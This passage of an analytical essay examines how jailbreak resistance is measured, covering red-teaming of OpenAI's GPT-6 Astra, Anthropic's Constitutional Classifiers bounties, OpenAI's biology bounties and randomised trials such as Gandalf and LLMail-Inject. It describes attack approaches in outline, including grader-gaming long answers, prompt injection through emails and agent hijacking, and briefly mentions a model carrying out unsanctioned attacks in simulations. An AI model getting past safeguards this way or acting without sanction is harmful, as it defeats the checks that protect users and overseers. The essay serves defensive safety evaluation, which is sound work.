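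OpenAI seems to have had a later model, GPT-5.6, tested in several rounds. According to a summary of the model's system card by the security vendor Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, and the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. If the summary is accurate, these results are more informative than one timed success, which could be luck. Success in every round suggests that many jailbreaks existed.

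### GPT-6 Astra: no jailbreak, and no hours

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. The same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on external testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards using human experts and automated tools. They had grey-box access, which lies between an ordinary user's view and full knowledge of the system. An interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could probe likely weak points more systematically than a customer could. OpenAI had worked with outside red-teaming firms on earlier launches and argues that this helps because the firms know its policies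 and have had time to refine their methods.

To judge a jailbreak, OpenAI first checked how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked. If it unlocked any, OpenAI then measured how much the jailbreak degraded the model's abilities. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI measured this with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The four organisations found no jailbreak that met the criteria.

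The two results aren't comparable, so they don't establish a large advance on GPT-5.5. The institute's testers had to get forbidden content on a fixed list of queries, whereas OpenAI also weighed whether the model remained useful after the jailbreak. Checking this makes sense if the concern is real attacks, because some jailbreaks leave the model confused. But OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether the firms found nothing or found several techniques that fell short of them.

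OpenAI does not report the firms' names, the number of people, their pay or, most importantly, the hours they worked. Under the constant-hazard rule, 40 hours per firm without a jailbreak would support a mean time to first jailbreak of at least 53 hours, while 1,000 hours per firm would support at least about 1,335. OpenAI's statement is consistent with either number of hours, but the two would justify very different levels of trust in the safeguards.

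The lack of a published figure for human work is odder because OpenAI does give one for part of its own automated red-teaming. That part used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counted in the equivalent of Nvidia's older A100 chip, or almost 23 years of one such chip running continuously. The estimate covers only running the model under attack, not the models that generated the attacks.

OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company says it mitigated them. Much of this work used access that outsiders don't have, including the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It isn't clear whether those jailbreaks would have met the criteria set for the outside firms. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the firms' result means there was nothing to find. The firms may have lacked the access, the time or the right idea.

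OpenAI doesn't name any government tester in this part of the card. The UK AI Security Institute published a study of Astra on 28 September, but it covered unsanctioned attacks that the model carried out in simulations, not people's attempts to get past its safeguards.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's biological safeguards with a fixed set of requests rather than a timed search for jailbreaks. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests marked for refusal got a substantive answer, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary considerably in risk. Time to first jailbreak can't measure these failures, because they happen without a jailbreak.

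OpenAI added two appendices to the card later in September. The one on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, includes automated jailbreak tests but no external red-teaming of the safeguards. The other covers "dots", agents that run continuously on a user's behalf. Internal and external red-teamers tried to hijack them or make them leak private data, for instance by impersonating coworkers. After early attacks revealed weaknesses, OpenAI changed its rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation. It says the remaining attacks typically need significant setup and are often hard to reproduce. This describes the effort involved, but not in a way that can be compared with other tests.

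### How far expert hours can be generalised

A small team of specialists is a reasonable stand-in for a very capable attacker and, for most purposes, a better starting point than a crowd of volunteers. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did on Model B. It didn't time any novices, though, so it is unclear how much longer they would need or whether they would succeed at all.

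Cooperation with the developer can make the measured time too short, because feedback about blocks speeds up the search. The measured time can also be too long if the developer gives the testers only a few days, or a version with stricter settings than the public one. A reader who knew the access conditions could at least guess whether the measured time was too short or too long.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. The institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and OpenAI keeps a fuller report internal because parts of it might help attackers. If the company whose safeguards were broken in 30 minutes were named, attackers would also know where to start. But working hours, head counts, success thresholds and access conditions could be published without describing any attack. OpenAI has already published the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5.

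Collecting more observations would be more expensive than disclosing more. If a system takes around seven hours to break, having three or four experts attack it separately would take less than a week of one person's work, which is a small expense compared with launching a frontier model. Repeating the attack on a system that withstands hundreds of hours of effort would be a serious expense, and developers would probably have to combine a few long expert campaigns with cheaper sources of evidence.

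## Bug bounties and the rules that decide what counts

A bug bounty is an offer to pay people who find flaws in a system. It appeals to developers testing safeguards because hundreds of people may try for weeks, while the developer pays mainly for success. The developer writes the rules on who may take part, what counts as a jailbreak and who gets paid. Each rule changes how much effort a jailbreak appears to need.

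### Anthropic's closed programme

In January 2025, Anthropic published the results of a bounty on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. These screen a model's inputs and outputs, and are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, managed the programme, which lasted about two months.

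Around 800 people applied. Another Anthropic model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbreaking experience. *Constitutional Classifiers* counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave each of them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous to share. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the system to answer.

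The paper defines a universal jailbreak as an approach that reliably gets detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain. The bounty's test was stricter on breadth and looser on detail. A jailbreak had to work on all ten questions, but each answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The grading worked as follows:

1. A model with no training in refusing harmful requests answered each question several times.
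2. A language model picked out the key points that recurred in those answers and turned them into a marking scheme.
3. A language model counted how many of the points appeared in the red-teamer's answer, after decoding it if it was disguised.
4. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unrestricted model.

Participants learned which of their answers had passed, though not the scores, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once.

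Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were relevant and not replaced by a resubmission. None succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six even with all their reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

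One report at first seemed to pass on everything. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count the report, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a claim about the security of the whole system would have to include the report, because somebody who wanted the answers would have got them.

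Participants also targeted the marking scheme. Most of the best reports either reworded the questions to sound harmless or asked for very long answers that gained marks through their length. Anthropic judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores implied. It also tried a random sample of the participants' prompts on a model without safety training, and only about 16% got a passing answer, probably because the rewording had changed the questions' meaning. Much of the effort in the programme therefore went into prompts that would have failed even without safeguards.

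The result applies to a system that nobody could have sold. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot.

### Counting hours from logs

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No one kept timesheets, so the researchers estimated working time from logs of when each participant sent a query. They divided time into equal buckets, counted a participant as active in any bucket with at least one query, and multiplied the number of active buckets by the bucket length.

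The estimate of time worked depends heavily on bucket length. Suppose someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:12 and 10:40, and every bucket containing a query counts as work. Five-minute buckets give 15 minutes, 15-minute buckets give 30, and one-hour buckets give 60. Short buckets miss the time people spend thinking between queries, and long ones count breaks as work.

To choose a length, Anthropic surveyed participants partway through, paying $50 per response and telling them the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported. It then chose the length that brought the total hours calculated from the 69 respondents' logs closest to the total they had reported, and used it for all participants.

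The researchers used a bootstrap to see how much the estimate depended on who had answered the survey. They drew 69 respondents at random, allowing repeats, refitted the bucket length, and did this 100,000 times. The spread of the results gives an interval, but it will be too narrow if buckets are a poor model of how people work. To test the model, they fitted it to 45 respondents and predicted the total hours of the other 24, repeating this 1,000 times. For the interval to contain the reported total 90% of the time, it had to run from about the 0.05th percentile of the bootstrap results to the 99.95th, rather than the expected 5th to the 95th. The buckets evidently predict hours rather badly, and Anthropic widened the published interval to account for this.

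This procedure can't correct for the overstated self-reports that the paper warns of, because the same people supply the figures for fitting and for checking. The paper doesn't explain why they might overstate their hours, but people taking a paid survey about their own effort may well want to look diligent. If they claimed 25% more hours than they had worked, correcting for this would lower the mean to roughly 3,800 hours. Automation seems to be a smaller problem, since leaving out queries sent faster than a person could plausibly manage changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

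The 4,720 hours across 183 people come to about 26 hours each. Under the constant-hazard rule, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak support a mean of at least about 1,575 hours for participants like these to find one.

### The public demonstration

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to spend up to a week attacking an online version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels by any means and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

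Anthropic's post on the demonstration reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours. The description of its chart also gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who didn't. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

Anthropic accepted one of the four participants' jailbreaks as universal. It called a second participant's jailbreak borderline because that person had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the prompt considerably for some other questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $30,000 and paid the four a total of $55,000.

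Two campaigns of similar size had ended differently, but a lot had changed between them.

| | Closed programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Version not stated |
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339, open to anyone |
| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
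| Feedback | One resubmission for most of the programme | Automated grader, open to repeated tries |
| Top prize | $15,000, scaled to questions answered | $20,000, first finder only |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Several of these changes made the demonstration easier to beat. It had fewer questions, all in a single field, and participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The demonstration might also have been easier if it used the paper's improved classifiers, which refused far fewer harmless requests. Grading errors probably mattered little, since Anthropic found that a proper regrade would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

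Chance could also explain the difference. If both systems had the same constant hazard, and participants found one universal jailbreak in the combined 8,420 hours, there was a 44% chance that they would find it in the demonstration. Finding none in one campaign and one in the other is therefore almost no evidence that either system was stronger. But it does show that "no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" is a fragile description of a method, because a week of public attacks on another version could make it false.

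### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI publishes the rules of its jailbreak bounties but not the results. Its public Safety Bug Bounty covers problems such as agents that outsiders can hijack, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles those in private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

The first two of these biology campaigns used a ten-question challenge. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in July, covered ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September. The GPT-5 round offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts.

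OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, kept the $25,000 top prize and halved the number of biosafety questions to five. The prize would go to the first person to get answers to all five with one prompt, in a new chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI said it might make smaller awards for partial successes. The model was in scope only within Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. OpenAI invited a vetted list of biology red-teamers and considered applications from others. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

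In a notice of 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope.

OpenAI had not added a result to the programme's page by late October 2026. In its account of jailbreak testing, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers automated searches, four private red-teaming organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, but not the bounty. Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone won the $25,000, how many people tried or how long they worked.

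The card confirms Penligent's account of the institute's cyber tests. According to the card, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI's bounty rules don't promise participants any of this, so even if the biology prize goes unclaimed, experts with that access might still bypass the safeguards quickly.

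### How each rule moves the measured effort

Jailbreaks look harder to find when they must work on more questions. If a technique has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it will pass a five-question test 33% of the time and a ten-question test 11% of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, and the number of full passes can't exceed the number of successes on the hardest question. In Anthropic's closed programme, more than 30 of the 85 reports included an answer to the easiest question but only four included one to the hardest, so at most four could have passed on all ten. OpenAI's change from ten questions to five probably made its challenge easier, unless the five are harder.

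A higher standard for answers also reduces the number of reports that count. Nine of the reports submitted to Anthropic passed on more than six questions when answers needed half the detail, but none did when they needed full detail. The stricter count probably understates what the participants could have done, because Anthropic paid them once they reached half and they had no financial reason to add more detail.

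Requiring one prompt that works on every question also raises the measured effort. Four people in the public demonstration got answers to all eight questions, but only one had an undisputed universal jailbreak. The requirement makes sense if the worry is novices copying someone else's prompt, but a skilled attacker can use several. OpenAI's clean-chat rule also seems to exclude attacks that build up over a long conversation, which Anthropic's participants often used. The rule against triggering moderation is demanding too, but fair if moderation would lead to a ban.

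The direction of the effect is harder to determine when a bounty pays for partial success. Anthropic's sliding scale gave people a reason to continue even if they never expected to answer all ten questions, so they spent more hours attacking. But it also rewarded them for working on the easy questions or exploiting the grading when they might have been looking for a universal technique. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5, a participant with three answers out of five couldn't know whether they would be paid. Some would presumably stop sooner, and OpenAI would receive fewer reports of near misses.

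A prize that goes only to the first finder discourages long projects. Suppose 20 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, with an even chance that at least one of them succeeds. Each can expect $625 on average, which pays for about six hours at $100 an hour. If they all stop after six hours and find nothing, the campaign has tested the safeguard only against six-hour attacks, despite the $25,000 prize. The contest also ends once somebody wins, so it measures the time to the first jailbreak but not to the second or third. Anthropic paid later finishers in its demonstration, but it decided to do so afterwards, so the extra money can't have motivated them. OpenAI's July notice offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" without specifying whether only the first counts.

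Pausing account bans during testing makes a system look easier to break than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic says that in the real world it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers, but the demonstration included none of these measures. OpenAI may suspend or ban ordinary accounts for repeated attempts to get dangerous biological help. Its bounty rules require participants to have an existing ChatGPT account but don't specify whether these penalties apply to them.

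Vetting can shorten the measured time by removing people who would have logged hours without much chance of success, but it can also lengthen it by turning away some who might have succeeded. Anthropic rejected nearly half its applicants, largely because of how a model scored their written answers, and a skilled jailbreaker can write a poor application. Others may never apply because they work under a pseudonym.

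Secrecy mostly raises the measured effort. Participants who can't share findings have to start from scratch, while attackers outside the programme can copy each other. A non-disclosure agreement also deters researchers who want to publish, which leaves fewer capable participants. Developers still have a good reason for secrecy, since a working jailbreak for biological weapons questions shouldn't circulate before they have fixed it. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the number of participants or whether anyone won.

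### What a reward reveals about the price of a break

Stuart Schechter, a computer security researcher, argued in the early 2000s that the market price of finding a system's next vulnerability could measure its security. A company offers a reward and raises it until somebody claims it. If $25,000 goes unclaimed, finding a vulnerability probably costs more than $25,000, because otherwise someone would have found one and kept the difference. The method is appealing for AI safeguards because the result is in dollars and the company doesn't have to record anyone's hours.

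An unclaimed bounty is evidence that a break costs more than the reward only if the reward would draw people capable of breaking the system. They have to know about the bounty, be allowed to take part, accept the terms and think the work is worth their time. Suppose a specialist charges $200 an hour and would need 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, so that finding it would cost $20,000. A $25,000 reward would cover her time if she were sure of receiving it. If the bounty pays only the first finder and she thinks she has an even chance of being first, her expected payment is $12,500 and she won't try. The reward then goes unclaimed even though the jailbreak costs less than the reward. At those odds the reward would have to exceed $40,000 to attract her, and it would have to be higher still if more competitors reduced her chance of being first.

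A red-teamer may also be able to earn more elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical security flaw in its software, and up to $172,000 with bonuses. Finding software flaws and jailbreaking models are different skills, but someone with both could reasonably ignore a $50,000 biology prize that might go to somebody else.

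A claimed reward is stronger evidence, because it shows that at least one person was willing to do the work for that much. In the public demonstration, a $20,000 prize was enough to get one universal jailbreak, but an attacker couldn't count on buying one at that price. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour, because nearly all the participants went unpaid. Paying everyone $40 an hour would have cost $148,000. An attacker who doesn't know in advance who will succeed might have to pay about that much, while one who could hire the winner directly might pay far less than $20,000.

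Until OpenAI discloses why it raised its bounty from $25,000 to $50,000, neither sum puts a bound on the price of a jailbreak. If nobody had claimed the first sum, the increase would fit Schechter's scheme, in which the price rises when nobody claims it. But OpenAI may equally have raised the bounty because too few people applied, or because someone had won and it wanted people to find more jailbreaks.

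## Controlled comparisons of defences

Anthropic changed so much between its closed programme and its public demonstration that nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from the safeguards. A controlled comparison changes only the defence. Most large controlled comparisons use a harmless goal, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a password. Organisers can then recruit thousands of people and check each success automatically. However, a defence that protects a password well might not be good at blocking help with weapons.

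### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an organiser has 100 red-teamers and wants to know which of two defences is harder to break. The simplest fair design is to assign each person to a defence by coin toss. If people chose for themselves, the most skilled might all pick the defence that looked more interesting, and a difference in results could then be due to the attackers' skill. With random assignment, the groups differ in skill only by chance, which a statistical test can account for.

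Both groups should attack the same targets for the same length of time, with the same standard for success. If participants can stop whenever they like, a defence that merely looks unbreakable will make them give up early, and few of them will break it.

Ideally, participants also wouldn't know which defence they face, since someone who thinks they are up against a company's newest system may try harder or quit sooner. This is difficult in practice. Attackers usually have to work out what is blocking them to get past it, and real attackers often know already. Hiding the defence from whoever grades the answers is much easier.

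An organiser can compare the defences more precisely with the same 100 people by having each person attack both, because a person's skill then counts equally for A and B. But people learn from the first defence and may be tired by the time they reach the second, so half should start with A and half with B.

The analysis should treat each participant as one observation. If 100 people send 500 prompts each, the 50,000 prompts are not independent tests, because each person's prompts draw on the same ideas and skill. One participant who finds a working technique and repeats it could add hundreds of successes.

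The two defences should also refuse harmless requests at the same rate. Almost any defence becomes harder to break if it blocks more, so comparing one that refuses 1% of harmless requests with one that refuses 10% mostly measures strictness.

### How self-selection reverses a ranking

Suppose defence A is twice as hard to break as defence B. On easy requests, 10% of attempts succeed against A and 20% against B, and on hard requests, 1% and 2% succeed. Participants make 1,000 attempts against each defence, but they choose which requests to try. Most of the attempts on A are for easy requests, and most of those on B are for hard ones.

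| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 80 / 800 (10%) | 40 / 200 (20%) |
| Hard requests | 2 / 200 (1%) | 16 / 800 (2%) |
| All attempts | 82 / 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 / 1,000 (5.6%) |

B has the lower attack success rate overall even though it is the weaker defence on both kinds of request, an example of Simpson's paradox. The organiser could correct this by reporting easy and hard requests separately. The same reversal can happen if stronger attackers choose one defence and weaker attackers the other, and this is harder to correct because organisers rarely have a measure of attackers' skill. Competitions can make the problem worse by offering more points for harder targets, which gives the best teams a reason to concentrate on them.

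### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, compares four systems that Anthropic had people attack through its bounty programme. The last-generation system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The exchange classifier reads the output together with the input, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. The two-stage cascade first runs a classifier that uses little compute, then sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. In the production system, the first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute.

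Participants had to find one strategy for eight questions on the same kinds of weapon as in the closed programme. The pass mark for an answer was again half the unguarded model's score. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
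|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems had lower rates of high-risk finds than the previous generation and refused less real traffic, so Anthropic didn't get the improvement by making them stricter.

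Participants reported how long each attack took to develop. Four attacks on the last-generation system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours, while the one attack that did so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk finds on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one on the production system took 30. Anthropic points out that 30 hours was the highest minimum for any system. But the minimum tends to fall as more attacks are found, so the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time even if the systems are equally strong.

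Anthropic published total working time only for the production system, an estimate of 1,736 hours based on logs. Participants made one find in that time, or about 0.6 per thousand hours. The other three systems have no hourly rate, so the comparison uses finds per query, which is a poor measure here. Participants sent the production system about 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute, so they can't have put much thought into each one. If people attacking one system send more small variations of the same prompt, its rate per query falls even if the defence is no better.

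Counting only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused is also a problem, because this filter depends on the defence being tested. A more sensitive classifier would refuse more of the same users' queries, so more users would be counted, and their additional queries would lower the system's rate.

The paper doesn't describe any random assignment. Anthropic tested the systems in separate campaigns and changed the rules between them. For the two-stage cascade and the production system, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and marking schemes to practise on, and stopped charging queries to their credits. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Some of these changes should have made participants more likely to find attacks, and others less likely. The model behind the classifiers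 changed too, though Anthropic argues that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

Chance could also explain much of the difference. The production system received 22% of the queries sent to it and the last-generation system combined. If the two were equally hard to break per query, there would be a 15% chance that the production system accounted for no more than one of their 14 finds. The same calculation for the exchange classifier, with two of 15 finds, gives 25%. Pooling all three newer systems and comparing them with the last generation gives 4–5%. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but almost none about which is best. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty's results may not hold for stronger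 attackers.

### Gandalf, a randomised trial

Lakera, an AI security company, runs an online game called Gandalf in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that used a version of the game. The trial ran for just over five weeks in October and November 2024, and about 15,400 players sent almost 280,000 prompts.

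The software randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three versions of the chatbot: a general assistant, a text summariser, or a chatbot that talks only about wizards. The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to the model to protect the password. The next three levels used stronger defences in random order: a filter that blocked certain words, a checker that asked the same model whether a reply gave the password away, and a long, detailed instruction. The final level combined all three. Players had to find the password on each level to reach the next.

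Lakera also tested the defences on two sets of harmless prompts. One had 1,000 everyday requests, and the other had 60 borderline requests, which the researchers wrote to look suspicious, such as questions about ciphers. These are the results for GPT-4 as a general assistant:

| Defence | Players who failed | Average prompts per successful player | Everyday requests blocked | Borderline requests blocked |
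|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Model checker | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The long instruction stopped the most players and blocked few harmless requests. But it also made the model's answers shorter and changed their content even when the model didn't refuse, which counting refusals alone would not detect.

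The last row is a real case of selection reversing a ranking. The combined defence contains the long instruction and adds two more barriers, so it should be at least as hard to beat, yet a smaller share of players failed against it. The likely reason is that only players who had already beaten all three stronger defences reached the final level. (The paper's main text puts success on this level at just 2.9% for the general assistant, which doesn't match the 22% implied by the table, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

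Comparisons among the three stronger defences have a milder version of this problem. Random order balances out practice and tiredness, but players who reached the word filter second or third had already beaten at least one of the others. Counting only the first of the three that each player met would avoid this. Lakera's cleanest comparison is probably between the chatbot's jobs, because it counts every player who was randomly assigned. On all three models, players solved the most levels against the general assistant and the fewest against the summariser. With GPT-4, the averages were 1.73 and 1.28.

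The trial wasn't blind, because a line on the screen hinted at each defence, and players didn't all spend the same time, because they could leave when they liked. For the first three weeks, a bug put a second, wrong password in the general assistant's long instruction. Pfister and colleagues believe this had little effect, but it could plausibly have made the level harder. They also spent more time perfecting the long instruction than the checker, and they warn against concluding that instructions are generally stronger than checkers. Random assignment can show which of two particular defences is harder to break, but a better-built checker might have done as well as the long instruction.

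Pfister and colleagues also took the last prompt from each session on the three stronger defences and replayed it against all three, leaving out prompts that the short instruction could block and sessions with the summariser. Only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by all three defences, which suggests that they catch different attacks and work better together. Replaying prompts gives every defence the same attacks, so differences in skill between players can't distort the comparison. But a player who had met a different defence would have adapted to it, so a defence can look stronger in a replay than against people attacking it directly.

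### Many defences, one pool of attackers

Competitions can compare dozens of defences at once because all the attackers come from the same pool. In an early example, the capture-the-flag contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, teams built defences to protect a six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions, then attacked each other's (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). Teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 passed a check that the chatbot could still answer ordinary test questions, which prevented a team from winning with a chatbot that refused everything.

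Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, so the organisers ranked each defence by how many teams had broken it. The winning defences all used decoy secrets.

The success rate also depends heavily on the unit of analysis. The 65 attacking teams extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 conversations, but they eventually succeeded in 610 (51%) of the 1,186 cases in which a team tried a particular defence. Teams tried only about 40% of the possible pairings, and they chose which. Each time a team broke a defence, its value in points fell by 15%, so teams had a reason to prefer defences that few others had beaten.

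Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge used a similar design for attacks on an AI email assistant. Participants wrote emails with hidden instructions meant to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 participants in two phases. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and let 292 teams choose among 40 combinations of two models, four tasks and five defences.

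Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, but that rate is a poor measure of any one defence because teams often developed an attack on one combination and then reused it on others, where it needed far fewer attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore report the team success rate, the share of teams attempting a combination that eventually solved it. The table gives this rate for one task on GPT-4o-mini, in which the message had to make the model leak a figure from another email, and the average number of attempts across all four tasks. It also shows how many first-phase attacks each detector caught when the researchers replayed them, and how many of 1,000 genuine business emails it wrongly flagged.

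| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught in replay | Genuine emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting (marks emails as data, not instructions) | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker (looks for signs in the model's activations that it has left its task) | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 5% |
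| All combined | 17% | – | – | 10% |

The three detectors rank in the same order on every measure of strength. This agreement is better evidence than any single measure, because each measure has a different weakness. Teams chose what to attack, the attempt counts leave out teams that never succeeded, and the replayed attacks can't adapt. The order also held among teams that had solved several combinations. But the judge flagged 5% of genuine emails and the classifier none, so some of the judge's advantage comes from being stricter.

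The number of attempts also varied widely between teams and tasks. The average of 506 attempts against the judge has a standard deviation of 948, so a few very persistent teams account for much of it. Against the classifier, teams needed an average of 157 attempts on the first task and only 49 on the second, probably because they had done most of their learning by then. An organiser who tested one defence only on the first task and another only on the second could mistake this gap for a difference in the defences' strength.

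The second phase, in March and April 2025, had 110 new teams. None got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft had updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, and added new instructions, input cleaning and a list of blocked attacks, so it's impossible to tell which change helped. Weaker attackers probably don't explain this, since the old classifier caught only 43% of the new attacks, compared with 60% of the old ones.

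### How many finds a comparison needs

Even a well-designed comparison will be inconclusive if it produces too few finds. Suppose red-teamers spend equal time on A and B, the hazard is constant for each defence, and A is twice as hard to break. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference if there is none.

1. If the defences were equally strong, each find would be equally likely to come from A or B. If A is twice as hard to break, two-thirds of the finds will come from B.
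2. After *n* finds, B's share will vary by chance around its true value. The standard deviation is 0.5/√*n* if the true share is a half, and about 0.47/√*n* if it is two-thirds.
3. To keep false alarms to 5%, the organiser declares a difference only if B's share is more than 1.96 standard deviations away from a half. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true share of two-thirds has to be 0.84 standard deviations beyond it.
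4. The distance between a half and two-thirds is one-sixth, so 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* + 0.84 × 0.47/√*n* = 1/6. This gives *n* ≈ 68.

Rounding up to 70 allows for finds coming in whole numbers. By the same method, a fourfold difference takes about 20 finds and a tenfold difference about nine. Anthropic's four campaigns produced 21 high-risk finds in total.

If red-teamers average 15 hours per find on B and 30 on A, they need about 700 hours on each defence to reach 70 finds in total, which a well-funded developer could afford. But if A is as strong as Anthropic's production system, with one high-risk find in 1,736 hours, and B still takes half as long per find, they would need about 40,000 hours on each defence. At $40 an hour, testing both would cost about $3.2 million.

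Some organisers would rather count the people who succeed within a fixed time than every find. The number of participants then depends on how often people succeed:

| Success rates on the two defences | Participants needed per defence | Expected successes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 42 | 38 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 60 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,320 | 70 |

When success is rare, the number of successes matters far more for comparing defences than the number of people. Gandalf's thousands of players were enough for the early levels, but on the final level nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it was set up as a general assistant, and successes elsewhere were scarce.

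These numbers assume that finds are independent. Three variations of the same jailbreak from one person provide little more evidence than one find, so if people submit such variations, the organiser needs more than 70. Having every participant attack both defences can reduce the number needed, provided that what they learn on one doesn't make the other much easier to break.

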